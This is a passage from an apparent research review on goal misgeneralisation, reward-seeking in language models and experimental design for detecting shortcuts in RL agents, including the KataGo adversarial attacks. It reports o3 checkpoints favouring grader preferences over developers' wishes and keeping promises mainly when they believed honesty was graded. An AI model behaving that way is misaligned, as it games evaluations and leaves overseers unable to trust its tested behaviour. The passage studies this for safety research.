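A gap can still arise even if the model doesn't deliberately favour the grader. In one published transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but not that the leadership liked double ones. Training may have made facts about graders easier to recall, which is different from choosing the grader when preferences conflict. But in a transcript from the promise task, the model recalled both preferences and chose the grader's. The researchers picked these transcripts by hand, so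 the transcripts don't show how often each case occurs.

The trend also comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be right. The null result is also hard to interpret, because Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work and warn that a poor set-up could hide reward-seeking in a new model. So far, the o3 result shows that the effect can occur, but not that reinforcement learning generally causes it.

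### When variety helps and when it backfires

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever accompanies success, including habits that did not cause it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a small simulated policy. A trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it correlated positively with the rewarded quality, and less common when it correlated negatively. A trait that never appeared could not spread. Pretraining therefore matters, because it gives a language model the concept of a grader before reinforcement learning begins. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning, combined with its advantage under the reward, was a better predictor of how the behaviour later developed than frequency alone.

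Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework is meant to help developers find and address the causes of unwanted traits.

An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, leads to the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. This seems to contradict the results from small agents, in which variety favoured the intended goal. The toy model divides a language model's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that rely on skills specific to the environment. In a simplified version, let $p$ be the share of attempts that involve reasoning about reward, and let $q_R$ and $q_L$ be the success rates with and without it. Then

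$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \eta\,(q_R - q_L)$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose that $p$ starts at 1 in 1,000, that reasoning about reward initially raises the success rate by 50 percentage points, and that 100 steps of practice in an environment steadily close this gap as the local skill improves. With $\eta = 0.02$ and 1,000 steps in total, the outcome depends on how many environments share them.

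| Environments | Steps in each | Final share reasoning about reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.16% |
| 10 | 100 | 13% |
| 100 | 10 | 93% |

With many environments, the model practises each local skill too little for it to catch up with the habit of thinking about reward, which every step strengthens. The calculation assumes that this habit carries over fully between environments and that local skills do not carry over at all. If local skills also carried over fully, the gap would close after 100 steps in total, and the final share would be 0.16% in every row.

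*Physics of RL* relies on similar conditions for its conclusion: reasoning about reward must give an advantage on average, and must transfer at least as well as the alternatives. The paper describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them. A reader raised a more basic difficulty in a comment, that arithmetic also generalises widely and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same could be true of carrying out the user's request. Variety in training favours general strategies over local ones, but it does not determine which general strategy the model will learn.

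Varying the coin's position in CoinRun discourages the shortcut because an agent that only runs right then loses reward. Moving the coin in just 2% of training levels was enough to help. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) shows the process in a small maze agent. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the rest. The agent first drifted up and left, then headed reliably for the corner region, and finally went straight to the cheese.

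No new environment has that effect on a model that correctly predicts what its grader rewards. In the terms used for the moved cheese, its regret is zero on every level, because the substitute goal is the reward itself. More variety should therefore favour the intended goal when it breaks the link between a shortcut and the reward, and when the agent can learn the alternative. It should favour reward-seeking when the model can already represent its grader, when thinking about the grader increases reward in many environments, and when the skills that would replace this thinking transfer less well. A flawed grader adds to the pressure towards reward-seeking, since pleasing it sometimes earns more reward than doing what the developer wanted. If the grader were perfect, the two strategies would earn the same reward, and which one the model adopted would depend on its earlier training and on which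 is easier to learn.

### General and still not the task

For an agent in a game, good performance in very different environments is evidence against a shortcut. It is much weaker evidence for a language model, because a disposition to please graders can carry over to thousands of new tasks. Such a disposition can even have the properties of a generalised representation. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that linear probes on its model Claude Fable 5 could distinguish environments that were easier to exploit from those that were harder. Steering the model's activations against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. The model therefore contained information about the grader and used it.

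New tasks, however unfamiliar, cannot expose reward-seeking if they use the same kind of grader. A test needs cases where the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants, or where the model believes that nobody is grading. Even then, a reward-seeking model may not behave badly. *Physics of RL* notes that such a model might work out what a good grader would reward and behave well as a result.

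Further training to correct the model runs into the same problem. If developers penalise broken promises, the model may learn to keep promises, or it may learn that this grader penalises breaking them. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise in only 9% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An evaluator who tested only the copy with that belief would have judged the model fairly honest.

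## Designing an experiment that separates the two explanations

Suppose a PPO agent sees a small maze from above and has to carry a key to a door. The outer wall has four panels in random places. One is the door, which has a keyhole, and the other three are blank. In every training maze the door is red and the blanks are blue, green and yellow. Touching a panel with the key ends the episode, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if that panel is the door. The agent succeeds in 98% of mazes with new layouts. The methods for studying real agents all apply to this hypothetical one.

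The task variable is the door's position, and the rival feature is the red panel's position. The two are identical in every training maze and every new layout, so the 98% result doesn't distinguish between them. A less obvious rival is that the agent may have learned to avoid blue, green and yellow.

### Predictions before tests

The experimenter should write down what each rule predicts before testing, since it is easy to invent an explanation that fits the results afterwards. The table gives the share of mazes in which an agent would pick the door if it followed each rule perfectly and chose at random whenever the rule did not single out a panel.

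| Test | Change from training | "Go to the door" | "Go to red" | "Avoid blue, green and yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New layout | Walls and positions only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Repainted floor | Floor colour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Purple door | Door colour | 100% | 25% | 100% |
| Red blanks | Blanks turn red | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Swapped colours | Door and one blank swap colours | 100% | 0% | 0% |

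Swapping the colours is the best test, because a competent agent will go to a different panel depending on which rule it follows. The purple-door test is weaker, because an agent that fails may not recognise a purple door, and one that succeeds may only be avoiding the other colours. Turning the blanks red avoids the recognition problem, because the door looks exactly as it did in training. Repainting the floor measures how much an irrelevant change lowers performance. If the agent fails there too, its other failures may have nothing to do with the door's colour.

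Whether the agent fetches the key is a useful check on its competence. An agent that fetches the key and walks straight to a red blank is competently pursuing the wrong target, whereas one that never reaches the key is failing to act competently at all.

An agent that ignores the keyhole and touches a panel at random scores 25%. If the rules let it try $k$ different panels, it would score $k/4$, so with four tries it would always succeed, as in the corridor with the long step limit. If the four colours are assigned at random in each test maze, an agent that always goes to red also scores 25%, because the door is red in a quarter of the mazes. To tell it apart from the random agent, the experimenter has to split its score by door colour, which gives 100% for red doors and 0% for the rest.

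### Reference agents

If the agent fails with swapped colours, a flaw in the test may be the cause. For example, the keyhole might disappear when the game shrinks the picture, as thin lines did in the experiments on colour and shape. Experimenters can check for this by training a reference agent on the altered environment with the same network, algorithm and number of steps, as Witty and colleagues did with their benchmark agents in Amidar.

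The reference agent should train on mazes with randomly assigned colours. If the door were always blue during training, the agent could learn to go to blue, and its high score would not show that the network can find a keyhole.

Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) used a related check in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They changed the range of starting conditions in three standard control tasks, so they supplied an "oracle" agent for each task to verify that every case their tested agents failed could be solved. An oracle's success shows that some agent can solve a case, while a reference agent's success also shows that the tested agent's own training method can learn to solve such cases.

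A second reference agent is useful for testing the network's internals. It trains on the same randomly coloured mazes but gets its reward for reaching the red panel, wherever the keyhole is. The experimenter then has one agent that should follow the keyhole and one that should follow red, and can check that the probes and edits distinguish the two agents before using these methods on the agent in question.

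### Probing and editing both variables

The experimenter runs the original agent, with its weights fixed, in mazes with randomly assigned colours, where the positions of the door and the red panel are independent. They train one linear probe to predict the door's position from a layer's activations, and another to predict the red panel's position. The usual controls are to fit the same probes to the raw picture and to an untrained network's activations, and to keep the layouts used for fitting out of the test set.

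To edit the door's position, the experimenter needs a second maze that differs only in which panel has the keyhole. With the agent on the same square in both mazes, the edit copies only the part of the activations that the probe reads:

$$h' = h + P(h^* - h), \qquad P = W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W$$

Here $h$ and $h^*$ are the activations in the first and second maze, and $W$ holds the probe's weights. Because $WP = W$, the probe now gives the second maze's answer, while the rest of $h$ stays the same. The experimenter repeats the edit at every step and records which panel the agent touches. To edit the position of red, the experimenter follows the same procedure with the other probe and a maze where two panels have swapped colours. Edits of the same size in random directions serve as a control. The probe-based edits can still produce activations that never occur in normal play, so it is important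 to get a clean result on the reference agents.

The last step is to repeat the probes and edits in larger mazes and with door colours not used to fit the probes. The experimenter should keep the probes fixed at first and fit new ones only if the original ones fail.

### What each pattern of results supports

| Swapped-colours test | Probes and edits | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the door | Door readable; only the door edit redirects the agent | The agent uses the door's position. If this also holds in larger mazes and new colours, the representation is generalised to that extent |
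| Goes to the door | Door not readable | The behaviour stands; the probe, layer or variable was probably wrong |
| Goes to the red blank | Only red readable; only the red edit works | Shortcut, with no sign that the agent represents the door |
| Goes to the red blank | Both readable; only the red edit works | Shortcut; the door's position is present but does not guide the choice |
| Sometimes door, sometimes red | Both edits work | The agent uses both; find out when each one wins |
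| Fetches the key, then wanders | Neither edit works | The agent is fragile, but this is not evidence that it follows red |
| Goes to the door, but fails in larger mazes | Only a newly fitted probe reads the door there | The agent uses the door's position through a narrow code |
| Any failure | The reference agent fails too | The test is uninformative until the environment is fixed |

Real networks often give mixed results. The maze agent that Mini and colleagues edited pursued both the cheese and the corner, so it would belong in the row where both edits work. An experiment may also find a variable that a probe can read but that has little influence on the model's behaviour. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports a weak causal link between whether a probe read the board correctly and whether the model's next move was legal.

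### Seeds, not episodes

Langosco and colleagues reported an 89% preference for the yellow gem over 102 episodes, which gives a 95% interval of about 82% to 94%. That interval applies only to further episodes with the agents they tested. Agents from new training runs may prefer a different object, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

A claim about what a training method produces therefore needs several training runs, and each run counts as one observation. Suppose the experimenter trains $N$ agents and tests each in $m$ episodes. The standard error of the average choice rate is

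$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nm}}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between agents' true choice rates and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between one agent's episodes. If agents go to the door half the time on average and $\sigma_b = 0.3$, then $\sigma_w^2 = 0.16$. One agent tested in 1,000 episodes gives a standard error of 0.30. Ten agents with 100 episodes each give 0.096 for the same number of episodes, and raising that to 1,000 episodes each only lowers it to 0.095. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls a result from one seed "an anecdote".

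Unanimous results also leave room for exceptions. If ten out of ten agents go to the red blank, as many as 26% of training runs could still produce an agent that goes to the door, because at that rate all ten would go to the red blank about 5% of the time ($0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$). With thirty out of thirty, the upper limit on such runs is about 10%.

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much variation between runs affects published comparisons. They ran each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then drew small samples of runs, like those in most papers. The median score across games varied so much between samples that a reliable estimate took 50 to 100 runs. They recommend the *interquartile mean* instead, which drops the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest.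 It varies less than the median, and a few extreme scores have little effect on it.

The interval comes from the *bootstrap*. A program draws $N$ runs from the original $N$, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interquartile mean. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With several games, it draws separately within each game. For the maze, where every agent takes all the tests, it should draw agents rather than individual scores, keeping each agent's scores together.

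The interquartile mean can hide the result this experiment is designed to detect. Suppose eight agents go to the door in 2%, 3%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 10%, 90% and 95% of mazes with swapped colours. The interquartile mean is about 7%, so a reader couldn't tell from it that a quarter of the training runs learned to find the door. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting the share of runs above each possible score, and that plot would show the two successful agents. With only eight agents, printing all eight scores is simpler.

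The number of runs also affects how reliable the interval is. Agarwal and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow with three runs per game and good with about ten or more, but they were pooling 26 games. Ten agents in one maze provide far fewer scores, so their interval is less reliable. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes the bootstrap its default but warns that it generally needs more data than the alternatives. Delfosse and colleagues used three seeds for their 95% intervals on the rebuilt Atari games, so those intervals may be too narrow.

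When an experimenter runs many tests, some will give a striking result by chance. To guard against this, the experimenter can name the swapped-colours test as the decisive one in advance, or require a stricter confidence level for each test.

### Searching for failures

The tests so far depend on somebody already suspecting that the agent relies on the colour red. An automated search can find failures that nobody predicted, if it varies the relevant features.

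Lin and colleagues assume that agents fail more often on harder cases. The tester describes each test by a few numbers, such as a cart's starting position and speed, and marks which value of each should be hardest. The program tries those values early and otherwise places each new test where earlier tests are sparsest. For example, if a parameter runs from 0 to 1 and the program has tried 0.3 and 0.8, the next test goes near 0, because 0 is 0.3 from the nearest earlier test and the midpoint between the two tests is only 0.25 away. The program therefore tries extreme values early by default, but a simple transformation gives priority to the middle of the range when the hardest cases lie there.

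They applied this to four well-trained agents that rarely failed. The table compares it with random testing, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Task | Failures in 100,000 random tests | Random: tests to first failure | Failure-based: tests to first failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 226 | 492 | 63 |
| Land a spacecraft | 164 | 533 | 70 |
| Drive an underpowered car uphill | 56 | 2,177 | 444 |
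| Make a humanoid robot walk | 112 | 1,261 | 525 |

The method needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. Several competing methods search for low rewards, which doesn't help on the pole task because every successful episode earns the same reward. On the car task, where low-reward cases surrounded the failures, one of those methods needed only 96 tests, after 2,000 preparatory runs.

Lin and colleagues also mapped the failures of agents trained with eight algorithms on the first three tasks. Many failures formed blocks near the cases they had marked as hard, and these blocks appeared across algorithms. Other failures were isolated points elsewhere, which only the evenly spread tests could find, though inefficiently.

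A shortcut is more likely to cause scattered failures, or a cluster of them in an unexpected place, because the feature it relies on may have nothing to do with difficulty. An agent that relies on a door being red may fail when the door is blue, though a blue door is no harder than a red one. Evenly spread tests will reveal that failures begin as the hue moves away from red, but only if the door's hue is one of the maze's parameters. The tester can then turn that pattern into a hypothesis.

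### Adversarial opponents in Go

In a two-player game, an opponent can search for weaknesses without a list of parameters, because it can steer play into any position that the rules and the other player's replies allow. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used an opponent to search for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself, and combines a neural network with a search through future moves.

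The researchers trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, whose network it could query but whose weights it could not see. The first adversary beat KataGo without search by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers blocked that trick and trained a new adversary, which tricked KataGo into letting it capture a large group of stones that formed a ring. The new adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Even when KataGo used ten million steps of search per move, the adversary won 72% of the time.

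The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in normal play. This suggests that it wins by exploiting a specific weakness, not by being the better player. Human experts also learned the strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs. KataGo's judgement of whether a group is safe is therefore excellent in the positions that usually arise but badly wrong for certain ring-shaped groups.

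Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to close the gap:

- KataGo's developers had started a small share of its practice games from positions like those in the attack. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. But a retrained one, still using rings, won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 steps of search per move.
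- The researchers alternated between training KataGo against an adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. A separate new adversary then won 81% of games at 512 steps of search, after less than 5% of the training computation that the defended network had used.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case convolutions caused the blind spot. Ring attacks beat that too.

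Tseng and colleagues conclude that these programs fail to represent ring shapes, and suspect that a program trained only by playing against itself learns a faulty way of judging groups. But their evidence is behavioural, and a probe might show that the network does encode the ring and that later layers misuse it.

It is not known whether the gap is still open. KataGo has since adopted transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports stronger analysis with fewer misreadings of complicated fights. There seems to be no published attack on these networks, but the earlier transformer result is a reason not to assume they are safe. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a network that combines convolutional and transformer blocks, partly to handle ring patterns. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026),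 the eight-time world champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can now beat the top programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves. His claim is not a controlled test, but it fits the earlier findings.

The maze has no opponent, but a second network could design mazes in which the tested agent fails and the reference agent succeeds. Requiring the reference agent to succeed rules out impossible mazes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches for settings that defeat a trained agent without training an adversary.

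### Unguessed rivals and published tests

A search can find a failure, but to explain it the experimenter still has to guess which feature the agent relies on. The best place to start is the program that generates the training mazes. The experimenter could list everything the program can vary and check what never varied, or varied only together with the door. This would turn up the colour red, but it might miss a quirk of the drawing code, such as a faint line beside every door. Even an agent that passes all five tests may be looking for a small dark spot rather than a keyhole, which only a test with a dark spot on a blank panel would reveal.

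A published test also loses its value once developers train on it. After KataGo trained on the known attack positions, its results against the original adversary no longer indicated how it would handle other rings. Tseng and colleagues learned more by training new adversaries against each defended network. For the maze, the equivalent is to choose some changes only after training has finished and to keep others private. If a developer trains an agent on mazes with swapped colours, a perfect score on the swapped-colours test shows only that the network can learn to solve such mazes, which the reference agent's score already shows.
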